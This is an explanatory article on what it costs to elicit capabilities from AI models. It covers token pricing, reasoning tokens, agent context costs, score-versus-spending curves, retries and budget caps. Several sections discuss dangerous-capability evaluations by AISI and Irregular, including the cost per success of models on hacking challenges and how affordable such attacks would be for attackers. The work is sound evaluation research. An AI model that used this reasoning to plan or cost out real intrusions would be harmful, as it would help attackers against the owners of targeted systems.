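# Measuring what it costs to get a capability out of an AI model

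## What does it mean to ask what a capability costs?

The cost of an AI capability is what someone must spend to get a model to do a given kind of work to a given standard, such as fixing a software bug or breaking into a test network. Companies that run language models quote a price per token. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, and OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts it at about four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word. The price per token is not enough to work out the cost of a job, because the number of tokens used varies with the model, the instructions and luck, and some attempts fail and someone has to pay for another.

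### From prompt to bill

A provider's price list has at least three rates, for input tokens (the text a user sends), output tokens (the text the model writes) and cached input (text the provider has already processed and can reuse at a discount). OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.40 per million tokens of cached input. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists the same input and output rates, with cached input at $0.20.

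Many models work through a problem in reasoning tokens before they answer, and the provider bills these as output even though the user never sees them. In a sample usage record in OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning tokens. At Astra's rate, that output would cost about 4.7 cents, including 4.1 cents for the reasoning. If a response hits its length limit while the model is still reasoning, the user pays but gets no answer.

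A real bug fix shows how these rates turn into a bill. In Xarray, a Python library for scientific data, coordinates stored as 32-bit integers came back in a wider format, with no error message, when a user combined dimensions into a single index. This bug is one of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues that come with tests. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) had Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), fix this bug and four others repeatedly while varying the prompt and the amount of thinking. Depending on detail, the description of the xarray bug takes 129 to 600 tokens, on top of about 1,100 tokens of standing instructions.

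A model by itself only produces text, so other software, called the scaffold, has to carry out what it writes. The scaffold gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns, which makes it an agent. In each turn, the model writes a command, and the scaffold executes it in a sandboxed copy of the project and returns the result to the model along with everything that came before. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides such runs into setting up, exploring the code, fixing, validating and closing out. Exploring and fixing take nearly two-thirds of the turns.

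Each turn sends the model the whole history again, so the model reads far more tokens than the conversation contains. Suppose a conversation starts at 1,700 tokens and grows by 1,000 per turn (the growth rate is invented). By turn 35, the median length of Smékal's runs on the xarray bug, the conversation is about 36,000 tokens long and the model has read about 650,000 in total. Bai and colleagues calculate the price of one turn by adding up fresh input, output, text newly stored in the cache and text read back from it, each multiplied by its own rate. The token bill is the sum of these prices over all turns.

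The median cost for the xarray bug was $0.46. Across all five bugs, output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost, because nearly all the input came from the cache at a discount. Some services also charge for things other than tokens. In an example in Anthropic's *Pricing*, a one-hour coding session with 50,000 input and 15,000 output tokens costs $0.705, including $0.08 for the session's running time. Caching most of the input reduces the total to $0.525.

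Those 46 cents paid for one attempt, which is a single run that ends in success, failure or at the budget limit. A verifier determines the outcome. Here the verifier is the benchmark's test suite. In a hacking exercise it may be a captured flag, a secret string that an agent can find only by breaking in, and in other fields it may have to be an expert. In Smékal's analysis, the model failed to fix the xarray bug in about four of 495 runs, and failed to fix a bug in the web framework Django in roughly one run in seven. Failed runs cost money too. Cost per task is the average spending per attempt, successful or not, while expected cost per success is the total spending divided by the number of successes.

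For the same bug, model and scaffold, moving from the lowest thinking setting to the highest multiplied the cost by six, and cutting the description to its barest form more than doubled it. Smékal also tried giving the agent the finished fix, and runs then cost between 5% and 19% of what they cost with the full description. Those figures exclude the cost of finding the fix.

### Elicitation and its budget

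Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, and it includes choosing the prompt, the scaffold and the thinking setting. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous capabilities, lists the usual techniques. Evaluators write better prompts, add tools such as a command line, build scaffolds, generate several answers and pick the best, or have copies of the model criticise one another. AISI cites research in which the gains from such techniques are comparable to those from five to twenty times as much training compute.

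Without this work, a low score is hard to interpret because it may come from the test rather than the model. In guidelines for evaluators, METR (2024), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, separated "spurious" failures from limits with no obvious fix. A spurious failure can happen because a scaffold accidentally cuts off the task instructions, or because an agent habitually submits answers without checking them, even with plenty of budget left. METR had not tested whether failures fall into such groups and described its recommendations as reasoned guesses.

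Smékal first stopped every bug-fixing run at 60 turns, and 112 runs hit the limit. With a limit of 120 turns, 108 of those runs finished the job. Scoring the model at 60 turns would therefore have counted 108 solvable runs as failures. A turn limit is one form of elicitation budget, which is the tokens, money, time or expert labour that an evaluator allows.

### The score-expenditure curve

If a model's score depends on the budget, one number cannot describe the model, and an evaluation should measure how the score changes with the budget. In a July 2026 note on metrics of agent ability, METR writes this relation as s(x), the score an agent reaches at expenditure x. The score can be a grade on one task, the probability of solving it, or the share of a benchmark solved. Expenditure can be money, tokens or time. The curve can be used to find the score at a chosen expenditure or the least expenditure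 at which the agent reaches a chosen score.

The two readings can rank the same two models differently. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Spent per task | Model A solves | Model B solves |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 30% | 5% |
| $1 | 45% | 25% |
| $5 | 48% | 50% |
| $20 | 50% | 65% |
| $100 | 50% | 80% |

With $1 of spending, model A scores 45% and model B scores 25%. But B is cheaper for reaching a score of 50%, which costs $5 with B and $20 with A. The ranking changes because their curves of score against spending cross somewhere between $1 and $5. If one model scored at least as high as the other at every level of spending, it would also cost no more to reach any given score with that model, and the two comparisons would agree for any budget or target score.

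METR's note sets out five metrics that need only the agent's own curve. One is score at fixed expenditure, which most evaluations report. It works well enough where curves flatten early. Model A scores about the same at $5 as at $100, but model B's score depends heavily on the budget chosen.

Score at practical plateau is meant to avoid that choice. The evaluator raises spending until the score almost stops improving, then reports that score. Model A gets 50%. Model B gets no figure because its score is still rising where the table ends. It gains 15 points between $20 and $100, so 80% is only a lower bound. The measure is undefined when a curve doesn't flatten within any budget that someone is willing to try. A flat stretch also doesn't prove that the model has reached its limit. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, point out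 that a turn cap or a timeout can produce one.

Expenditure at fixed score has a different limitation, which is that it is finite only if the model can reach the score. In the table, model A does not reach 60% at any level of spending. The cost at a fixed score is the expenditure of the cheapest available model that reaches it, which here is 10 cents for 30% (model A) and $5 for 50% (model B). If each new generation of models did the same work for a constant fraction of the previous generation's cost, this metric alone would capture all progress. METR sees some reason to doubt that progress follows this pattern, because new models seem to reach scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any price.

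A fourth metric, returns to expenditure, measures how much the score rises as spending increases. In many studies, each tenfold increase in spending adds roughly the same number of points. In others, a power law fits better, so a 1% rise in spending raises the score by a constant percentage. There may also be no consistent pattern.

To calculate an expenditure-adjusted score, the evaluator first decides what success is worth. The evaluator then finds the budget at which the agent's value minus its cost is highest, and the score that would be worth the same amount if it were free. Suppose a solved task is worth $10. Among the budgets in the table, both models then do best at $1. Model A nets $3.50 per task, equivalent to a free score of 35%, and model B nets $1.50, equivalent to a free 15%. If a solved task is worth $1,000, the best budgets are $20 for A and $100 for B, and the adjusted scores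 become 48% and 70%. So which model is "more capable" can depend on what a solved task is worth to the buyer. METR does not recommend any one of the five metrics for general use, and its note includes another group of metrics that compare the agent with a human.

Drawing the curve requires choices that the notation does not show. An evaluator can record the score at successive points of one long run, or start separate runs with different budgets. METR warns that the two methods give the same results only if the agent does not plan around its budget, and a person with a week works differently from a person with a day. The evaluator can also spend the same total on one long attempt or several short ones, which AISI's *More compute, more capability* calls serial and parallel allocation. A long attempt leaves room to find and repair mistakes, while several short ones raise the chance that at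 least one succeeds. Finally, x should include every cost, including any experiments the agent's work depends on, which are not counted in token spending.

### Why the budget matters for dangerous capabilities

For a dangerous capability, the position on the curve also indicates who can obtain it. McFadyen and colleagues treat results at high cost as evidence of what well-resourced actors could achieve, and results at low cost as evidence of how accessible the capability is and how people with fewer resources could misuse it. In AISI's tests, no model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI notes that budgets of that size become easier to afford as the cost per token falls, so what only a rich actor can buy today may later be available to many. In the invented table, a tenfold fall in the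 price of running model B would cut the cost of reaching 80% from $100 to $10, but an evaluator who always tested B with the same generous number of tokens would see no change. Money is not the only barrier, since malicious actors also differ in their skill at elicitation and in the expertise they need to write prompts and judge the output, as AISI observes in its protocol.

### Three ways to count

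Researchers have proposed three kinds of measures to use in place of the token price. Cost per task and expected cost per success are both in money, so they are easy to compare with a budget or an expected gain. But they also vary with how the provider sets its prices. For example, Anthropic charges half its usual token rates for batches of work that can wait, so the same job can have two costs on the same day.

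Compute accounting measures test-time compute, the computation used to run a model on a task rather than to train it. A price discount doesn't change this figure, but outsiders have to know or guess the model's size to calculate it.

Evaluators who report an elicitation budget still present the score as the main result, but they also state what they allowed, such as tokens, attempts, tools and expert hours. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to go further and report capability as a function of test-time compute over a wide range. They also want evaluators to describe the protocol, including whether the agent could resubmit an answer and whether it was told that its last answer was wrong.

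## Why does the price per token mispredict the bill?

The bill for one attempt is a sum of four token counts, each multiplied by a price:

bill = (fresh input × input price) + (cached input × cached price) + (reasoning tokens × output price) + (answer tokens × output price)

*Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of research-level physics problems, uses this formula to price its runs. The token counts are known only after the run, so anyone who compares two models by list price assumes that both will use about the same number of tokens of each kind.

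Even token counts taken after a run can give the wrong bill. When the models in the physics benchmark use tools, the published counts of reasoning and answer tokens cover only the last turn, and anything a model wrote in earlier turns is counted as input. Output costs five times as much as fresh input at GPT-6.2 Astra's rates, so a bill calculated from these counts would be too low.

### Reasoning length

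Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, checked how often comparing list prices gives the wrong answer about which models cost less. They gave eight models 11,872 questions from nine datasets, covering competition mathematics, visual puzzles, science, programming, open-ended chat and factual recall. They added each model's input and output prices per million tokens to get its list price, then compared that with what the model actually cost.

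| Model | Listed price (input + output) | Total cost of all nine datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $30.00 | $768 |
| GPT-5.2 | $15.75 | $527 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $14.00 | $1,169 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $6.00 | $37 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $3.60 | $290 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $3.50 | $643 |
| GPT-5 Mini | $2.25 | $53 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | $1.50 | $23 |

Gemini 3 Flash's listed price is less than a quarter of GPT-5.2's, yet it cost 22% more to run. Eight models form 28 pairs, and comparing each pair on nine datasets gives 252 comparisons. The model with the lower listed price cost more in 55 of them (21.8%). That share was lowest for open-ended chat (10.7%) and highest for MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in many subjects (32.1%).

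Those are the results of the first version, from March 2026. In May, Chen and colleagues published a revision that still compares eight models but uses twelve sets of tasks, some of them for agents. The share of reversals rose to 32% of the 336 comparisons.

The price per token mispredicts the bill because models can write very different numbers of reasoning tokens for the same question. In one of the team's examples, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash solved a problem about lottery odds by the same method and reached the same correct answer. GPT-5.2 wrote 461 reasoning tokens and a 562-token answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 11,749 reasoning tokens and a 586-token answer. GPT-5.2's output cost 1.4 cents at $14 per million tokens, while Gemini 3 Flash's cost 3.7 cents at $3 per million. Over all nine datasets, reasoning accounted for $626 of Gemini 3 Flash's $643 cost.

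To test this explanation, Chen and colleagues set the price of reasoning tokens to zero and ranked the models again. The average number of reversals per dataset fell from 6.1 to 1.8, out of 28 pairs. On MMLU-Pro, the dataset with the most reversals, the number fell from nine to two. Kendall's τ, which expresses the same result on a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings), rose from 0.563 to 0.873 on average. The test changes only how the tokens are priced, whereas a model that did no reasoning might write longer or worse answers.

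According to the paper's cost table, 25 of the 55 reversals in the March figures involve Claude Haiku 4.5, the only model that ran without extended reasoning. In the most extreme one, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Haiku on MMLU-Pro despite having a lower listed price. That reversal compares a model that reasons at length with one that hardly reasons at all. Without Haiku, the reversal rate falls from one in five to 16%, or 30 of 189 comparisons. Sixteen of those 30 come from two pairs of models with nearly the same listed price, Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash with Kimi K2.5, where a small difference in token use is enough to change which model costs more.

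The other 14 are harder to dismiss. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash cost $219 and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $74, although Opus's list price is more than eight times Flash's. So a large gap in list price usually predicts which of two reasoning models will be cheaper, but when the prediction is wrong, it can be wrong by a large amount.

Each model in the study ran at one reasoning setting, but users can often change the setting. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, gave GPT-5.4-mini five competition mathematics problems at low and at high effort. The list price was the same at both settings, but the average call cost 1.0 cents at low effort and 4.1 cents at high effort. The model answered four of the five problems correctly at each setting, though five problems are too few to draw conclusions about accuracy.

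Moon's main experiment compared two requests that should have been equivalent. One explicitly asked Claude Sonnet 5 for high effort, and the other omitted the effort setting, whose documented default is high. Across 150 calls each, the explicit request cost 8.0 cents per call and the other cost 7.0 cents. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.2 to 2.0 cents, so the difference is probably not due to chance. However, Moon did not randomise the order within each pair, and always queued the explicit request first.

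### Tokenizers

Prices per million tokens also lack a common unit, because each family of models has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Two tokenizers can cut the same text into different numbers of tokens. If, for example, one turns a contract into 1,000 tokens and another turns it into 1,300, the second model costs 30% more to read the contract at the same list price. Its price per token would have to be about 23% lower to match the first model's cost. The gap tends to be larger for languages and notations that were rare in the text used to build the tokenizer.

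Tokenizer differences also affect comparisons of token use. In the price reversal study, Gemini 3 Flash generated 8.6 times as many reasoning tokens as Claude Opus 4.6, but each model's count uses its own tokenizer. A tokenizer difference as large as the one in the example would explain only a small part of that gap, but it could determine which of two models is cheaper when they write similar amounts of text.

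### Agents that resend their context

Most of the tokens agents use are input tokens. Bai and colleagues ran eight models on the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, four times each, using the OpenHands scaffold. On average, a bug took about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-turn question about code and 1,200 times as many as a chat about code, mainly because the agent resends the history with each call to the model.

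If the history grows by a steady amount per turn, the total that the model reads grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. The example in the previous section started at 1,700 tokens and grew by 1,000 per turn. Suppose that 300 of those 1,000 tokens are the model's own output and the rest come from tools. At GPT-6.2 Astra's rates, with every repeated token read from the cache, the bill looks like this (amounts are rounded):

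| | 35 turns | 70 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens read in total | 654,500 | 2,534,000 |
| Fresh input | $0.29 | $0.57 |
| Cached input | $0.25 | $0.99 |
| Output | $0.42 | $0.84 |
| Total | $0.95 | $2.39 |
| Total if nothing came from the cache | $5.66 | $21.11 |

Doubling the number of turns doubles the cost of output and of fresh input, but it quadruples the cost of cached input, which goes from the smallest item to the largest. This may help explain why two studies of bug-fixing agents report different cost breakdowns. Bai and colleagues found that text read back from the cache was the largest cost in every phase of Claude Sonnet 4.5's work. In Smékal's runs with Kimi K3, output made up about half the cost. Both can be right, because the breakdown depends on how long the runs are, how much text the tools return, and how steeply the provider discounts cached input.

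That discount isn't part of the headline price. The 70-turn run would cost about $1.90 with Claude Fable 5.2, whose cached rate is half of Astra's, excluding any charge for storing text in the cache. The discount also applies only while the text is cached, and providers keep it for a limited time. Bai and colleagues used the rate for five minutes of storage in their calculations. If a test suite runs longer than the cache lasts, the provider bills the whole history as fresh input, which would raise the input cost of turn 35 in the example from about 2 cents to 29.

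The number of turns and the size of the history depend on how a model works. On the same bugs, Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5. The models ranked much the same by token use on the 230 bugs that all eight solved, so the gap wasn't simply due to some models putting more work into harder bugs. GPT-5 opened and edited fewer files. Among the models with the highest token use, about half of all file actions were on files the agent had already opened or changed. When Bai and colleagues sorted the four runs on each bug by cost, accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. The expensive runs had the most repeated viewing and editing.

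The instructions also affect the bill. Across the bugs in Smékal's experiment, replacing a full specification with a plain prose description raised token spending by 29.7%.

### Identical runs with different bills

The bill varies even when the model, prompt and settings are fixed. Chen and colleagues ran 60 competition mathematics questions six times each on three of the models they tested. On average, a question's longest run used 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as its shortest. The largest ratio was 9.7, for one question with GPT-5 Mini, while the ratio for Gemini 3 Flash never exceeded 2.

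For agents, Bai and colleagues report that the most expensive of four runs on the same bug cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, with differences of up to 30-fold in extreme cases. Smékal measured a typical spread of 1.34-fold, and none of the task descriptions he tried narrowed it. These figures are not directly comparable because the ratio of the largest to the smallest bill tends to grow with the number of runs.

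Random variation in cost matters most to someone paying for a single job. When Chen and colleagues repeated a question, the standard deviation of GPT-5 Mini's reasoning length was 38% of its mean. Over 60 questions of similar cost, independent variation of that size would shift the total by only about 5%. The datasets in the price reversal study have between 60 and 4,326 questions, so chance could reverse the ranking of two models with similar costs, but it can't explain the large reversals.

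Forecasting the bill from the task itself has not worked well. In the price reversal study, forecasts based on prompt length were off by an average of 3.94 cents per question, only slightly better than the 3.98 cents from always guessing the model's average cost. Forecasts based on the cost of similar questions were off by 3.06 cents. Experts' judgement of difficulty is also a weak guide. Bai and colleagues compared token use with experts' estimates of how long each bug would take a developer to fix, and 6.7% of the bugs rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average bug rated at over an hour.

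They also asked the agents to look at the code and estimate their own token use. The correlation between estimated and actual use was at best 0.39, and every model guessed too low. Making the estimate cost Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 more than twice as much as doing the task. In Smékal's experiment, a trial run worked better. One 11-cent run on a new bug was enough to predict the cost of runs with other descriptions and thinking settings, typically to within 36%, compared with 161% without any measurement.

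### How cost-per-task figures are built

Several organisations now publish measured costs. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, added cost per task to its Intelligence Index and began counting cached input in its costs. Cost per task is the total cost of running a model on every evaluation in the index, divided by the number of tasks.

The company's chart has since described the figure as a weighted average, and the weights can change it a lot. Suppose an index has 1,000 short questions that cost 1 cent each and 100 agent tasks that cost $2 each. Dividing the total cost by the number of tasks gives 19 cents, while giving the two evaluations equal weight gives about $1. Neither is close to what anyone would pay for either kind of task. The mix of tasks also changes over time. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine evaluations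 for version 5.0.1 of the index, in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and most of the evaluations differ from those in version 4.1.1. A model's cost per task may therefore change between versions because the tasks changed.

Price reversals also occur on the index. In early June 2026, running the full index cost $3,357 with GPT-5.5 and $4,685 with Claude Opus 4.8, and the two models scored within a point of each other. By list price, Opus 4.8 should have been cheaper. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) gives its output price as $25 per million tokens, and *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) lists GPT-5.5's at $30. If both bills had been entirely for output, Opus 4.8 would have needed about two-thirds more tokens to cost 40% more. The companies' current models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2,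 have the same input rate and the same output rate, so list prices don't rank them.

Other leaderboards report cost and score separately. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that sets abstract visual puzzles for AI systems, plots each system's score against its average cost per task. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project led from Princeton University, reports accuracy and cost for combinations of a model and a scaffold, since either can change the bill. A plot of score against cost lets a reader pick out the systems that no other system beats on both. Each system usually appears as one point, or a few points at different reasoning settings, so the plot shows only a small part of that system's score-expenditure curve.

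A third approach is to match models by performance and then compare their costs. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this with DeepSeek V3.1, a Chinese model, and a smaller American model of roughly the same ability. The American model cost about 35% less on average for comparable results, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

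The result reversed in 2026, when CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, which it considered the most cost-competitive American reference model. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

Matching models by performance keeps a weak model from looking like a bargain, but the result then depends on who matches the models and which tests they use. According to DeepSeek's data, V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. CAISI, using some tests that were not public, found it closer to GPT-5, which was about six months older than those two. An evaluator who accepted DeepSeek's figures would have compared V4's costs with those of stronger and probably more expensive models, which would have made V4's cost advantage look larger.

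### Failures in the average

Without such matching, a model that immediately gave up on every task would have the lowest cost per task on any leaderboard, because the average includes failed attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the second-lowest total bill in the price reversal study, but Chen and colleagues analysed cost regardless of whether the answers were right, so their totals can't show whether it was good value.

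Agents often use more tokens when they fail than when they succeed. Bai and colleagues compared 100 bugs that none of their eight models fixed with 230 that all of them fixed, and the models generally used more tokens on the unfixed bugs. The difference was under half a million tokens per bug for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and about two million for Kimi K2. They suggest the likely reason is that models can't reliably recognise a hopeless task, so they keep searching and re-reading until something stops them. A high average cost per task can therefore come from expensive successes or from long failures, and the average doesn't distinguish between them. If two models both cost $1 per attempt, and one fixes nine bugs in ten while the other fixes three, dividing cost by success rate gives about $1.11 per fixed bug for the first and $3.33 for the second.

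## How is the cost of one success calculated?

Dividing the average cost of an attempt by the success rate gives the expected cost per success only under certain conditions. Suppose each attempt costs C on average and succeeds with probability p, regardless of how earlier attempts went, and someone keeps trying until one succeeds. Call the expected number of attempts N. The first attempt always happens. With probability 1 − p it fails, which puts the person back at the start with another N attempts to expect. So

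N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p,

and the expected spending is C/p. If an attempt costs $1 and one in a hundred succeeds, a success costs $100 on average.

C has to be the mean cost over all attempts, because failed attempts cost money too. *AIChipBench* (2026), which tests agents on designing AI chips, notes that dividing the median cost by the success rate generally gives a different figure. A few very long runs can raise the mean a lot while hardly changing the median.

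Some researchers leave failures out of the cost. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) calculates costs only over runs that finished its software task, on the grounds that a failed run has no finished job to price, and reports failures separately. The median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, compared with 81,510 for the median completed run, so a budget based only on completed runs would be too small.

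The amount a person spends to get one success also varies widely around C/p. When p is small, spending C/p gives about a 63% chance of at least one success, and a 95% chance requires spending about three times C/p.

### Cost-of-pass and expected cost per success

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, calculate C/p separately for each model on each problem. They took up to 128 questions from each of six datasets, gave every model eight tries at each question, and priced the tokens at list rates. Their "frontier" version takes the cheapest option for each problem, whether a model or a human expert. METR describes this as routing each task to the cheaper producer, rather than having people and models work on it together.

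The price of an expert's answer is the expert's hourly wage multiplied by the time the question takes. A two-digit sum costs one or two cents. A question from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, takes about 12 minutes and costs $9 to $20, and a graduate-level science question costs about $58. Erol and colleagues assume that a qualified expert always gets the answer right, and use the top of each price range.

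The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the costs are out of date, but they show how the measure behaves. The average AIME question cost $14.67 when the only choices were GPT-4o mini and the expert, and $2.03 when they were o3-mini and the expert. Nearly all of that money went to the expert, since one attempt cost less than a tenth of a cent with GPT-4o mini and about two cents with o3-mini. Having the expert answer 22 of the 30 questions at $20 each would average $14.67 per question. With o3-mini, having the expert answer three questions would account for nearly all of the $2.03 average.

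When Erol and colleagues replaced American wages with Indian ones, the expert's price fell to $4.55 and the o3-mini figure fell to $0.49, even though the model was the same. So on hard problems, the frontier cost depends mostly on how many questions the models never solve and what people charge to solve them.

In December 2025, Irregular, a security company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, proposed a similar measure in *When Success Rates Mislead*. Its expected cost per success divides the total spending on all runs by the number of successes. For a single task this is the same as C/p, but the two measures can differ over a set of tasks. Take two tasks that cost $1 per attempt, one with a 90% success rate and the other with 10%. Pooling equal numbers of runs from each gives $2 per success. Calculating each task's cost first and then averaging gives $5.56, because the hard task costs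 $10 per success. The pooled figure suits someone who will accept a success on either task, but someone who has to solve both should use the average.

### Why a low success rate can mean an affordable attack

Irregular gives results for one leading model on two of its hacking challenges.

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost per run | Average cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
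|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a misused cryptographic scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

On the first challenge, one success takes an average of about 58 failed runs at $3.83 each, plus one successful run at $2.87. The model is more than twice as likely to succeed on the second challenge, but a success there costs over four times as much, partly because Irregular allowed 1,000 iterations per run instead of 100. A failed run can continue to that limit, while a successful run stops when it reaches the goal.

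These figures may be much less precise than they look. If the 4.16% came from one success in 24 runs, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would be about 0.1% to 21%. At $40.18 per run, the cost per success could then be anywhere from $190 to $38,000.

Irregular argues that a challenge with a low success rate should count as practically solved if the cost per success is manageable. Many attackers need to succeed only once and can try many targets. A failed attack may leave the target unchanged and the way in still open, and the attacker is often hard to identify. Irregular considers $100 or even $1,000 per success affordable for such attackers.

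The argument is weaker for a group that wants to get into one particular, closely watched system, because a failed attempt can alert the defenders, who may then close off that route. If each failure on the cryptography challenge had a 1% chance of ending the attack for good, the attacker would succeed about 63% of the time. With a 10% chance, the success rate would fall to about 15%, and more money would not help. Irregular accepts that in such cases the probability of success in a few attempts may matter more than cost.

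The dollar figures also apply only to an attacker with the same setup as the evaluator. An attacker with better tools could pay less, and one who cannot reproduce Irregular's scaffold would pay more. Irregular suggests also reporting token counts, because a price cut can make an older dollar figure too high.

Irregular still uses the measure. Its *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 solved more of the company's multi-stage challenges than GPT-5.4, at a lower cost per success. Its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's cost per success was about the same as GPT-5.5's or slightly higher.

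### The budget cap

Both C and p depend on the cap at which the evaluator stops a run. Attempts are cheap under a very low cap, but almost none succeed. Raising the cap lets more succeed, but if it is very high, failed runs keep adding cost long after they have gone wrong. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* recommended calculating cost per success at several caps to find the lowest. AISI and Irregular did this on difficult hacking challenges, and in both sets of tests cost per success fell and then rose as the cap increased.

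A lower cap on tokens per run can reduce the tokens needed for one success. AISI's post gives illustrative figures for a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. At the 2-million cap, a success takes about 40 million tokens (2 million ÷ 0.05). At the 50-million cap, it would take about 167 million if every run used all its tokens. Successful runs stop early, so the real figure would be lower. But if the 70% of runs that fail all continue to the cap, they alone use an average of 35 million tokens per attempt, or 117 million per success. The higher cap would then multiply the tokens used per run by at least 17 and the success rate by only six.

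The higher cap can also use fewer tokens per success. If the model succeeded only 0.5% of the time with a 2-million-token cap, each success would take 400 million tokens on average. Some tasks need long runs. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after it raised the cap from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and for those, a low cap gives no successes however many runs are made. Runs with the 50-million cap cost only about $10 on average.

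No cap is best for every task. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) proves that for any fixed cap below the total budget, one uninterrupted run does better for some pattern of completion times. For instance, if every successful run needs one step more than the cap allows, restarting at the cap never works. Evaluators therefore have to find the best cap by measurement.

Irregular's second challenge may have had too high a cap. Its successful runs cost $7.15 on average, while the average run cost $40.18. If every successful run cost at most $10, stopping all runs at $10 would have cut the cost per success from $965 to about $240. But choosing a cap this way can make an attack look too cheap. When there are only a few successes, an evaluator who tries many caps and reports the lowest cost will tend to pick one at which the model succeeded unusually often by chance. A new set of runs at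 the chosen cap would correct for this.

### Repeated failures on hard tasks

Twenty-five runs of 2 million tokens use as many tokens as one run of 50 million. If each short run has a 5% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would succeed 72% of the time, compared with 30% for the single long run in AISI's illustration. But the 72% assumes that the model has a 5% chance on every task. A model that always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others also averages 5%, but it would still solve only 5% of the tasks with 25 short runs at each.

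Real cases usually fall somewhere in between. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that the chance is at most this high when success rates average p but vary with the task or with other conditions that repeated runs share.

In *The Retry Tax*, Huang (2026) calculated how retrying affects cost, using four GPT-5 runs that Bai and colleagues had released for each of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The calculation assumes that a service retries each bug from scratch until the tests pass or it reaches a maximum number of attempts. Huang averaged the results over every order in which the recorded runs could have occurred.

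| Attempts allowed | Bugs fixed | Spent per bug | Cost per fixed bug | Cost per additional fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7% | $0.42 | $0.70 | $0.70 |
| 2 | 66.1% | $0.61 | $0.92 | $3.02 |
| 3 | 68.5% | $0.77 | $1.13 | $6.96 |
| 4 | 70.0% | $0.93 | $1.32 | $10.14 |

The first attempt fixes most of the easy bugs, so later attempts go mainly to bugs that the model rarely or never fixes. As a result, the average cost per fix nearly doubles over four attempts. If every bug had a 59.7% chance of being fixed on each attempt, the average would stay at $0.70 and four attempts would fix 97% of the bugs. The last fixes cost much more than the average. Each additional fix from a third attempt costs $6.96, so if a fix is worth $5, the service should stop after the second attempt.

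How much extra attempts raise the cost per success depends on the tasks and the agent. Going from one attempt to four raised it by 24% for a typical agent on a set of customer-service tasks, and by 77% for a typical agent in another set of bug-fixing runs.

An attacker with many targets pays less per success by moving on to a new target after each failure than by retrying the old one, if the targets differ in difficulty and the attacker can't tell which are easy. In the earlier example with success rates of 90% and 10%, trying each target once costs $2 per success, while retrying until both succeed costs $5.56 per success. A cost measured by retrying one hard challenge can therefore overstate the cost to an attacker who doesn't care which target they succeed against.

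In image editing, too, retries succeed less often than first tries. In *RetryRoute* (2026), models passed 70% to 75% of first tries on one set of English-language requests, but only 14% to 29% of retries after a failure. Some or all of that drop may occur because the requests left to retry are harder, but the effect on cost is the same whatever the reason. If a first try succeeds 70% of the time and every later try succeeds 20% of the time, a success takes 2.5 attempts on average, rather than the 1.4 predicted by dividing 1 by the first-try rate.

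Switching to another model may not help much if both models fail for the same reason. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain, their first failures came at the same request 44.6% of the time, compared with the 5.4% expected if the positions were independent. Retrying still reduced the number of chains that no model completed, from 44 with one attempt per model to 19 with eight.

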